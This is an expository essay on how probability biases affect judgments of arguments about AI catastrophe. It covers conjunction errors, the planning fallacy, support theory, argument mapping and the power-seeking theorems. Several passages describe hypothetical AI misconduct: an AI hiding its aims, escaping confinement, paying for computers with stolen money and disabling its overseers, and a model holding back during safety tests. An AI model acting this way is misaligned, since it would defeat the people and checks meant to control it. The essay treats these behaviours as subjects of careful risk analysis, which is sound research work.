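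Juslin and colleagues tested 40 students in Uppsala, half of whom judged a whisky production line with four independent steps. At first they overrated the chance that every step would go right and underrated the chance that at least one would go wrong, as averaging predicts. They then made 60 practice judgments and saw the correct answer after each. Across the whole experiment, the typical error fell from 23 points to 9. People can learn to do better with this kind of feedback, but readers of arguments about the future of AI don't get it.

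Resemblance and averaging each leave some results unexplained. An average can't be higher than both parts, but 48% of 96 students ranked the combination of a runner's fast second half-mile and a mile in under four minutes as more likely than either part. Such cases are a minority. In *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, people ranked a combination above one of its parts about half the time and above both parts about 17% of the time. Against resemblance, Juslin and colleagues cite studies in which the fallacy was just as common when resemblance played no part. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* attributes the fallacy to averaging plus the support that the evidence lends to the added claim. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, defend another theory, that people follow the rules of probability but with random noise. Nilsson's marble experiment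 counts somewhat against this theory, because students who answered inconsistently were no more prone to the fallacy.

If readers mostly average the probabilities of the steps, then writing a probability beside each step and multiplying should remove most of the error. But if a good story persuades them, the probabilities they write down may also be too high.

Sundh and Denrell report in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates* that when people know the separate chances only roughly, a weighted average can track the true joint probability more closely than multiplying does. So a reader who averages might be quite good at telling which of two stories of similar length is more likely, and still rate both of them far too high.

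### Did people misunderstand the question?

Hertwig and Gigerenzer, the best-known critics of the Linda experiment, think that most of the participants made no mistake. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), they point out that "probable" can mean "plausible" or "credible" in everyday speech, and that listeners assume what they are told is relevant. The description of Linda is irrelevant if the question is purely about logic, so people reasonably look for a meaning of "probable" that would make it relevant. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word, as used in the Linda problem, to a non-native speaker. Only 7 of the students' 39 explanations were mathematical.

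Far fewer people broke the rule when they were asked about numbers of people. Participants read about 200 women like Linda and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of the 20 people in one study broke the rule, and 3 of 23 did in another, compared with 82% to 88% for the usual wording. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think about half of this gap comes from asking for estimates instead of rankings. They attribute the rest to the word "frequency", which has far fewer meanings than "probability".

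Tversky and Kahneman had already found that counting helps. In one version of the heart attack question, errors fell from 65% to 25% when they asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage. They concluded instead that counts make it easy to see that one group is part of another. They also ran a test that avoided the word "probability". Students bet on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those playing for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without its first green, even though the shorter sequence has to come up whenever the longer one does. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that the players may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens in any order, which would make the longer sequence the better bet.

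In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test. They gave 1,032 people online the counting questions from *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001), a joint study by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman. Each person saw only one version of each question. People asked how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers said about 10 on average, while those asked how many were bank tellers and also feminists said about 19. Clearer wording of "and" made no difference. The bias did not appear for a second character, the bohemian James. People estimated that about 18 in 100 men like him were Republicans and about 15 were both Republicans and artists.

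Counting therefore seems to correct the error for most people who can compare the two statements, but to be unreliable for people who see only one. Readers of a scenario about AI are usually in the second group, because they get the detailed story and rarely see the outcome stated without it.

The dispute over what "probable" means also has little bearing on the marble experiments, because their instructions explained that a probability is how often something would happen in endless repetitions. Those experiments are better evidence about chains than the Linda problem is, though their samples were small and a chain of two marbles is short. Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had built their problems to bring out the fallacy, so their percentages don't measure how common it is in ordinary life.

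### Many unlikely routes to one outcome

The opposite error affects disjunctive arguments, whose conclusion follows if any one of several claims is true. The chance that at least one of several independent things happens is one minus the product of the chances that each doesn't. Five independent routes to an outcome at 10% each make it 41% likely, and ten make it 65% likely. Someone who averages the probabilities would say 10% in both cases.

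Juslin and colleagues give the example of a production line whose four steps go wrong 5%, 2%, 0% and 1% of the time. Nearly 8% of the products will have a fault, although the average risk per step is 2%. Adding the risks gives 8%, so addition is a good shortcut when the risks are small. It becomes inaccurate when they are larger. For example, ten risks of 10% would add up to 100%, which would make a fault certain.

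A plan fails if any one of its steps fails, so overestimating its chance of success means underestimating the chance that at least one step will fail. Tversky and Kahneman warned that thinking in scenarios favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps. Even a careful plan can fail in dozens of ways, each too unlikely to make a convincing scenario.

Readers who judge each part of a disjunctive argument fairly may still be wrong to reject its conclusion. They may consider ten routes to the conclusion, find each one improbable, and infer that the conclusion is improbable too. They would be right if the ten routes were really one route described ten times, since when routes share causes, the probability that at least one occurs can be little higher than the probability of the most likely route.

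### Chains and routes in stories about AI

These experiments concerned marbles, whisky, personality sketches and the events of 1983. Applying their results to arguments about AI is an extrapolation, and the closest thing to a test of it is the study of the Istanbul forecasters, who judged one-sentence scenarios about the following year. Others have extrapolated further. Hertwig and Gigerenzer quote a 1985 worry that the fallacy could distort the public's view of nuclear reactor accidents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI will probably be disastrous, applied it to futurists in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

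The same calculation applies to stories about disaster. Suppose an AI system hides its aims from its developers, copies itself to outside computers, earns money, recruits helpers and finally disables whoever could stop it. If each step has an 80% chance, the whole story has a 33% chance, but a reader who averages the steps will judge it 80% likely. Reassuring stories also depend on several steps. If the engineers must notice the problem, the company must delay the product, its rivals must hold back too and the repair must last, four steps at 80% each give a 41% chance.

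Underestimating the chance that at least one of several things will happen can also favour either side. If ten independent routes to a catastrophe had a 4% chance each, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of them led to it. A sceptic who correctly judged each route unlikely could miss this. A pessimist might dismiss five ways of averting a catastrophe because each has only a 20% chance of working, but if they were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one worked.

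One person can easily make both mistakes at once, overestimating how likely a vivid takeover story is and underestimating how likely a takeover is by any route. Pointing out that the story has too many details to be likely is a good objection to it, but doesn't show how many other ways a takeover could happen.

Carlsmith's list of six premises partly protects against the first of these mistakes, because readers can see how many things have to be true. In the heart attack study, errors fell from 65% to 31% when people were simply asked to estimate the share of men over 55 before estimating the combination. A reader who gives each of Carlsmith's premises a probability of 80% can work out that all six together come to 26%, which is hard to do with a story. But readers of a list may also multiply too many badly judged stages and get a figure that is far too low.

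With safety measures, whether people judge the risk too high or too low depends on how the measures are combined. If three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, a system that needs all three to work has a 27% chance of failure, while a system that needs only one has a 0.1% chance. Someone who averages the three probabilities will estimate 10% for both systems, which is less than half the true risk for the first and a hundred times the true risk for the second.

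## What plans and scenarios leave out

A reader can multiply the probabilities of a story's steps correctly and still get the wrong answer, because the story contains only what its author thought of. Psychologists have studied such omissions most closely in people's plans for their own work, because they can later compare those plans with what happened.

### The planning fallacy

Scientists and writers often expect to finish their next project on time, despite long experience of finishing late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this the planning fallacy and blamed it on the evidence people use. Someone planning a book thinks about its chapters, the research already done, and the free weeks in the calendar. Psychologists now call this the inside view. Taking the outside view means ignoring most of those details and looking at how long similar books took.

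Planners who take the inside view tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely troubles, such as a strike or a late delivery, will delay a building project. The outside view avoids this error because the records of past projects include every delay, even those nobody would have thought to list. Kahneman and Tversky doubted that planners could match the outside view by adding some slack to the schedule, since they tend to stay too close to the original plan.

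Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days, or 48.6 if everything went as badly as possible. They actually took 55.5 days, excluding four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half met even their worst-case date. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77). They were somewhat like Ben's confidence in the earlier quiz, which ranked his answers perfectly but was far too high.

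Buehler and colleagues had 78 other students say every thought aloud as they estimated when they would finish a school assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for doing the work, 3% were about possible obstacles, and 7% were about past experience, nearly all of it successes. The students hadn't forgotten their failures, since most could describe a late project when asked. But they attributed their own lateness to causes that were more temporary and more specific to that project than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness.

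If people ignore the past because they don't see its relevance, making them connect it to the present should help. In the next experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Some first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. Others recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed the same pattern, and described how that might happen. In a final study, observers predicted when someone else would finish.

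| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error, early or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no special instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Students who linked the past to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Observers predicting for the students with no instructions | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

Recalling the past did almost nothing by itself. Linking it to the task removed the bias, although Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that writing a gloomier scenario, rather than the memories, may have caused the change. Predictions were still off by as much as before, but those that were too late now balanced those that were too early. This is useful to someone who manages hundreds of projects, but less useful to someone who has to judge a single case, such as whether the first very powerful AI systems will turn out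 badly.

The observers were too pessimistic about when the students would finish, and they were about four times as likely as the students to mention possible problems. So the planning fallacy is mainly a mistake people make about their own tasks, and it doesn't justify assuming that everything will take longer than people say. Outside forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress.

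Psychologists have found the same optimism in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a later study of ways to reduce it. Omission may not be the whole explanation, since *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people underestimate how long a task will take partly because they enjoy expecting an easy one. Paying them for accurate predictions reduces the bias, and paying them to finish fast makes it worse. An AI company stands to gain a lot by finishing first, which is a reason to doubt its schedule for safety work.

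### Missing branches

The students in these experiments made their own plans, but readers of an argument about AI usually get someone else's list of what could happen and have to notice what is missing. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people can notice such omissions. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, and theirs showed why a car might fail to start.

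The full tree had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw a tree with three of the six removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. People with a pruned tree should have moved all the failures from the missing branches to "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report the results in *Facts vs. Fears*. They calculated what the share for "other" should have been from the answers of people who saw the full tree.

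| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starter, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics | Starter, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience but did little better than the students. The instructions had warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities, so an essay's admission that its list is incomplete may not help its readers much. In another study, people shown pruned trees also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

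Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes that a fault tree leaves out. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust the tree to be complete (credibility). That trust would be reasonable if an expert had drawn the tree for use in a garage, but an essay by someone who wants to win an argument deserves less of it.

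### How listing possibilities changes their probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around effects like this one. According to their *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. When people weigh a description A against its alternative B, the judged probability of A is:

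support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Psychologists call spelling out the parts of a possibility "unpacking" it. Unpacking a possibility generally makes it seem more likely and its alternatives less likely, even if nobody has learned anything new about the world.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that doctors judged a diagnosis more likely when fewer alternatives were listed. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors judged the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

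Some of the doctors may have needed the reminder about appendicitis, in which case the longer list improved their judgment. But naming a possibility can also make people overestimate its probability. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, yet the average estimates added up to 164%. The physicians are unlikely to have forgotten that survival times vary, so they seem to have given too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the other three, which the question had lumped together. When medical students were given only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, their estimates added up to 99%.

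Unpacking can change time estimates too. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans reported in 2004 that people who listed the parts of a task expected it to take longer, which reduced the planning fallacy. But the effect depends on which parts are listed. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples didn't change probability estimates, while listing unusual ones lowered them. For instance, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". They may have thought of the named diseases instead of more common ones. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai report in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that time estimates follow the same pattern, so listing unusual steps that take little time could make a job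 look shorter.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues also found, in four experiments with 1,115 people, that a varied set of examples raised estimates more than a set of similar ones. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reported six studies in which extra detail often made an event seem less likely because it made the event harder to take in. An author who warns of "engineered viruses, swarms of tiny robots or some other means" may therefore alarm readers less than one who warns only of a takeover. Support theory describes a common tendency that may not hold for every list.

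### One scenario, told from both sides

Suppose a company plans to use a powerful AI system in its own offices for a year. A reader has to judge the chance that the system escapes, meaning a copy ends up running somewhere the company can't shut it down.

A worried author describes how an AI system could escape. The system finds a flaw in the software that confines it, copies itself to rented computers and pays for them with stolen money. The story omits the obstacles. An engineer might notice the huge amount of data leaving the building. The rented computers might have the wrong chips, or their owner might cut off a customer whose payments bounce.

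A reassuring account of an AI system may list the precautions but omit the ways they could fail. Suppose a company tests the system before using it, monitors it with a second program, and has engineers who can switch it off. The tests may not resemble the real work, and managers may put off a shutdown because half the company now depends on the system. Precautions that look separate can also fail together. Slovic and colleagues recount that a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their control cables apart.

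This example uses invented numbers in Tversky and Koehler's formula. Before reading either author, the reader gives escape a support of 10 and containment 40. Suppose a detailed account doubles the support for whichever side it describes.

| What the reader has seen in detail | Support for escape | Support for containment | Judged chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 10 | 40 | 20% |
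| Ways to escape | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Obstacles and precautions | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| Both | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The same reader could end up at 11% or 33%, depending on which author they read. Reading both brings the estimate back to 20% only because the two accounts have equal and opposite effects here, and 20% may have been wrong to begin with. If the reader had overlooked an important way to escape, the estimate should rise.

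Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. Here, the reader could list what might stop each way of escaping and how each precaution might fail. The company's staff could look for failures in the precautions with a premortem, in which they imagine that their plan has failed and write down why.

The reader should also check whether a new detail adds another route to escape or just another step in the same route, because only a new route can make escape more likely.

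### Which past cases to use

Listing what a story omits only works for omissions somebody can think of. The outside view doesn't have that limit, and Kahneman and Tversky turned it into a procedure. The forecaster picks a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and finds out how they turned out. The forecaster then makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how well such estimates usually predict results, and moves the estimate towards the class average.

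In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor correctly picks the better seller of two books 80% of the time, which they convert to a score of 0.6 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The editor should therefore add 0.6 of the 8,000-copy difference to the average and forecast 8,800.

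Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, promotes a version of this for budgets, called reference-class forecasting. As an example of how wrong such budgets can be, Buehler and colleagues mention the Sydney Opera House. Planners expected it to open in 1963 at a cost of $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. In 2005, the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use reference-class forecasting alongside their traditional methods, according to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

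That endorsement doesn't show how much the forecasts improve. Kahneman and Tversky said in 1977 that their own procedure had not been systematically evaluated. Buehler's tutorial experiment is also a reason for caution, because using the past made the students' predictions less biased but not more accurate. Copying their past record would even have made their predictions worse, because they remembered usually finishing about a day before the deadline but finished the tutorial much earlier.

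People disagree about which reference class to use for advanced AI. Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* strongly recommends the outside view, but only for projects broadly similar to earlier ones. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some questions, such as when researchers would find a cure for leukaemia, had hardly any relevant past cases. For most other questions, a forecaster has to choose among several possible classes. A large class gives better statistics but may include cases with little in common with the new one.

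The relevant historical precedents depend on what advanced AI is compared to. Treating it as a new technology suggests precedents such as electricity and aircraft, which did not cause human extinction, while treating it as the arrival of a more capable species suggests many cases that went badly for the less capable one. Another possible comparison is with past predictions of the end of the world. All of them have failed so far, but no one would have survived to record a correct one.

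Kahneman and Tversky's formula shows how much a corrected estimate can depend on the choice of reference class. They designed it for quantities such as sales, so applying it to a probability is only an illustration. Suppose someone's own reasoning gives a 30% chance of catastrophe, and they rate the predictive accuracy of such reasoning at only 0.2. If none of the cases in their reference class ended in catastrophe, the corrected estimate is 6%. If half of them did, it is 46%. The less people trust their own reasoning, the more the answer depends on the class, which they have to choose using that same reasoning.

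Smaller questions are easier to answer. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that two very different projects can be compared by the percentage they went over budget, even if their costs can't be compared. Similarly, a reader of the escape scenario could look up how often intruders get into well-defended computer networks, or how often companies postpone a launch when their own testers object. Those records would help with parts of the scenario, but the intruders in them were people, or programs weaker than the system in the story.

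## Writing the argument out so that gaps show

One student in Selden and Selden's study found the fault in a circular proof when the interviewer asked where a letter had come from. A reader can question an argument about AI in the same way, but prose makes it hard to see which lines need questioning. Rewriting the argument as a numbered list helps. The reader states the conclusion, lists the premises, writes out each inference, fixes the meaning of each key term, and then asks what would make each step fail.

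### One passage, step by step

This invented passage is typical of short statements of the case:

> An AI system can do almost any job better if it has more power. We should therefore expect capable systems to seek power. But people hold the power now, and a system can only gain it if we lose it. So capable AI systems will try to take control away from us.

The conclusion is the last sentence. Working back from it gives this list:

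1. More power helps a system reach almost any goal.
2. Capable systems do whatever helps them reach their goals.
3. So capable systems will seek more power (from 1 and 2).
4. A system can gain power only if people lose it.
5. So capable systems will try to take power from people (from 3 and 4).

Line 2 isn't in the passage, but line 3 doesn't follow from line 1 without it. Once written out, line 2 looks doubtful.

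The next step is to define "power", which could mean either control over people or the ability to get what one wants.

| | Power as the ability to get what one wants | Power as control over people |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | True almost by definition | Doubtful, since a system can prove theorems without controlling anyone |
| Line 4 | False, since someone who learns to drive takes nothing from anyone else | Much closer to true |

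Neither meaning of "power" makes both lines plausible. The passage seems to work only because readers switch from the first meaning to the second as they read. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes Carlsmith as writing that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". That is a reasonable claim about the first kind of power, but it doesn't support a claim about the second.

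Finally, the reader asks what would make each line fail. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives useful examples. Line 1 fails for short-term goals, because a player who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in progress shouldn't spend the time gathering resources. Line 2 fails when gaining power takes more effort than it is worth. Control of the universe might help Grace find good romance if getting it took no effort, but trying to get it would be a ridiculous way to look for a partner.

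A repaired version might be that some systems will have goals they can best achieve by controlling people, and no other aims strong enough to stop them from trying. This is less striking than the original, but it makes clear that researchers need to look into which goals training produces and how easily a system could gain control.

The meaning of "misaligned" can shift in the same way. Thorstad reduces a common argument to the premises that people will soon deploy many misaligned systems and that misaligned systems would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity. The first premise is easy to accept because even a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. The second is plausible only if the system's goals are drastically wrong. Much of the usual evidence concerns small errors in simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to open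 chests with keys and then started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Anyone defending the argument has to show that errors like this would become drastic in more capable systems.

Sometimes the misleading word is part of the field's standard vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behaviour and use the score, which they call a "reward", to adjust the system. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, complains that this name leads people to assume the system will want the score, when its function is to control how strongly training changes the system. With a more neutral word, anyone who thinks that systems do come to want the score would have to say why.

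### Argument maps and test scores

An argument map shows the same information in a diagram. The conclusion goes at the top, the reasons go in boxes below it, and an arrow joins each reason to the claim it supports. Premises that only work together, such as lines 1 and 2 above, share an arrow, while independent reasons get separate ones. Each objection is joined to the specific claim it disputes. The map makes it easy to spot a claim that has no support, or one that supports two branches.

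Most research on argument maps concerns students' scores on tests of critical thinking. Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a German service that summarises research for teachers, reports that a 2015 meta-analysis put the average effect of teaching critical thinking at 0.30 standard deviations. That would lift an average student to about the 62nd percentile. Van Gelder (2006), in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, claims that students gain about 0.8 standard deviations in a semester when taught with a method developed at the University of Melbourne around argument mapping. That would lift the same student to about the 79th percentile. But Van Gelder helped to develop the method, and the gain includes whatever the students would have learned that semester anyway.

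The review chapter *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking* also found the largest improvements mainly in courses on computer-assisted argument mapping, and only small ones in ordinary critical-thinking courses. But according to two meta-analyses it cites, the best method may be a unit on critical thinking within a course on another subject, taught by a specially trained instructor. The teaching method seems to matter a lot. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (Van Gelder, 2015) cites an earlier meta-analysis of 117 college-level studies in which the gains varied widely.

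In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied a 12-week undergraduate seminar. The students used software to map the arguments in excerpts from recent philosophy papers and got individual feedback every week. They improved substantially more than other students on the logical reasoning part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. But the study was not randomised, and the feedback may account for some of the gain.

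Van der Brugge (2018), one of Cullen's co-authors, argues in the doctoral thesis *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* that most critical thinking tests fall short of the usual standards for psychological tests. Even the reliable ones may measure little more than intelligence or careful reading.

The LSAT result is the closest of these to evidence about finding errors, because some LSAT questions require students to identify the flaw in a short argument. But the students already know that there is a flaw, and they choose from five descriptions of it. Nobody appears to have measured whether mapping a long argument helps people find errors they would otherwise have missed.

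### Grace's list of gaps

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote out the basic case for existential risk as it circulated in 2022, mostly in conversation:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one will probably be goal-directed.
2. What those systems want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it.

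Grace then listed about fifteen gaps and, for each one, described what the world might look like if it mattered. These descriptions are useful because they give readers concrete signs to watch for.

The first gap is a shift in the meaning of "goal-directed". Companies have good reason to want systems that are goal-directed in the sense that they get a job done. The second claim needs a much stronger sense, in which a system always takes whichever action scores best on one fixed measure of outcomes, and so tries to control anything that might help. If this gap matters, Grace suggests, a system might act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It would plan and forecast, but it wouldn't build tiny machines to manipulate everyone's brains, because its designers didn't build it to do that sort of thing.

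Other gaps are missing quantities. An argument that an AI system's values will differ from ours needs to say how much difference would be dangerous, since people's values differ too, and nobody knows the answer. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because a future designed without regard for boredom could consist of one pleasant moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. People writing a list from memory may forget a whole component, but a system that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong, which may or may not be disastrous.

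Grace also tried replacing "AI systems" with "corporations" throughout. Corporations pursue goals, their goals don't match humanity's, and they can do things no individual can, so by the same reasoning we should expect them to destroy the world. The obvious replies are that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, and that they may not be smart or coherent enough. But then the original argument needs a premise that AI systems differ in these respects, and a defense of that premise. Anyone can try this test on their own argument in a few minutes.

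Some of Grace's reassuring scenarios have become less plausible. In one, most customers want systems that turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. By 2025, as Tarsney notes, developers were embedding language models in agents that make plans and carry them out automatically. This makes the first claim more plausible but doesn't show that such agents seek control of everything, so the shift in meaning remains. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but saw no way to get from the basic case to near-certainty.

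### Arguments against the risk, written out

Torben Swoboda and six co-authors did the same for the other side in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They rewrote three arguments from the media as numbered premises and examined each one.

The first argument is that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today. Its main premise is that such talk has four effects: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry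 about existential risk. The written-out conclusion also implies nothing about how large the risk is, since talk of a danger can be distracting even if the danger is real.

The second argument claims that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and malice, and that since we have good reason to reduce those anyway, there is little need to study AI takeovers. If "failings" is defined narrowly, the premise could be false, because several research groups could create a danger together without any of them behaving badly. If it covers every decision that leads to harm, the premise is true of all technology and gives no guidance. Someone would probably also have to study takeovers to work out which failings matter most.

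According to the third argument, humanity must pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could threaten it, and people can step in at each one. They could decline to build the system, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could step in at the checkpoints after the system exists, because a system much better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get what it needs without permission. There is another gap in the last line, which is only that people can prevent a catastrophe. To be reassuring, the argument would also have to show that they will.

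### The power-seeking theorems

Some researchers tried to close the gaps in the power-seeking argument with mathematics. The best-known attempt is the 2021 work by Turner and colleagues. They proved two main results, which Thorstad labels "States with more options have more power" and "Preserving options tends to be optimal". Their definition of the power an agent has in a state *s* is:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

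V\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The average is over all the reward schemes the agent might have.

Suppose an agent can enter only one room from its first position, but any of three other rooms from its second. It stays for good in the room it enters, and only the rooms carry rewards, each a random number between 0 and 1. The formula then reduces to the average reward of the best room within reach, which is 0.5 for the first position and 0.75 for the second, so the second position has more power. In three quarters of the possible ways to assign the four rewards to the rooms, the highest reward is within reach of the second position, so that position is usually the better choice.

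Thorstad objects that the theorems don't prove what the argument needs, namely that many kinds of AI agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Nobody in this dispute questions the proofs themselves. But the theorems suggest at most that agents would avoid being switched off. That would help to explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that any system would try. The meaning of "power" also changes here. In the theorems, it means roughly how well placed an agent is to get what it wants, so even an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it.

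Thorstad's other main objection is to the shuffling, because a real agent's values come from its training. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Half of the ways of shuffling the two values favour robbery. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, three quarters of the ways favour a crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one.

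An earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), also covers a 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In their model, an agent divides resources among regions of the universe and is willing to drain the regions it is indifferent to. Thorstad objects that such models make the agent wise enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. The 2026 paper focuses on Turner's theorems and adds the criticism of the informal argument about misaligned systems.

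Turner has come to agree with much of this. A second paper, from 2022, extended the results to agents that don't always make the best choice, as long as someone could redirect them by changing their goal or some other setting. On the website TurnTrout, Turner says that the second paper, unlike the first, has a chance of applying to realistic systems, and that thinking in terms of perfect agents is misleading. In a harsher 2024 essay, Turner cites both papers as examples of "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets the thousands of hours spent on such theorems.

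Tarsney agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that power is useful for most goals, but defends part of the original idea with new results about an agent whose goals are unknown. If one position offers every option another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to prefer it. If it extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to prefer it and will accept some small risk to reach it. Survival usually qualifies, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, which is the only option a destroyed agent has.

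Real choices usually close off some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that in many such cases no way of ranking the agent's alternatives by power will predict what it does. The predictions are better for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which people worry about most. But Tarsney treats the agent's goals as unknown, so the results don't address Thorstad's point that training shapes those goals.

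*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override a system is a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal. This argument doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random, so it avoids Gallow's objection that results like these depend on how one imagines the random draw. The paper concedes that the size of the effect is an open question. Much of the dispute therefore remains, because a system with a slight reason to avoid being overridden may have much stronger reasons to accept it.

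### Safety cases and defeaters

Engineers in other industries already write out arguments this way, in what they call safety cases. A safety case starts from a main claim, such as "staff can use this model for a year without it copying itself outside the company", which is supported by smaller claims, each backed by evidence. One smaller claim might be that the model can't get past the company's network controls, and the evidence might be that it tried 200 times in testing and failed each time.

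Many safety cases also record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail even though the evidence for it is accurate. For example, the model may have recognised the test and held back, or the testers may have given it weaker tools than the staff will give it. For each defeater, the safety team either finds evidence that rules it out or records it as an open doubt. A doubt raised in one chapter is then less likely to be forgotten in the next.

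The format doesn't guarantee good reasoning. William Greenwell and colleagues looked for fallacies in real safety arguments, and their paper *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) gives engineers a list to check against. The list includes circular reasoning, ambiguous language and the omission of key evidence, all of which also occur in essays about AI. A case's list of defeaters can also be incomplete, especially if the same people wrote both.

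Some AI developers have also begun to work with safety cases, but outsiders can check only the evidence a company shares.

### Errors that rewriting misses or adds

Writing an argument out can show whether it is valid, but someone still has to check whether its premises are true. A tidy layout can make a false claim about what training does to AI systems look better supported than it is.

Rewriting can also change the argument. Thorstad lists Carlsmith's six premises as unconditional claims, whereas Carlsmith states each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Someone who thinks that nobody will build such systems could accept Carlsmith's fifth premise but would have to reject Thorstad's version of it. Thorstad points out the change, and it doesn't weaken the objections. But it would matter a great deal to a reader who copied the list and assigned probabilities to the premises.

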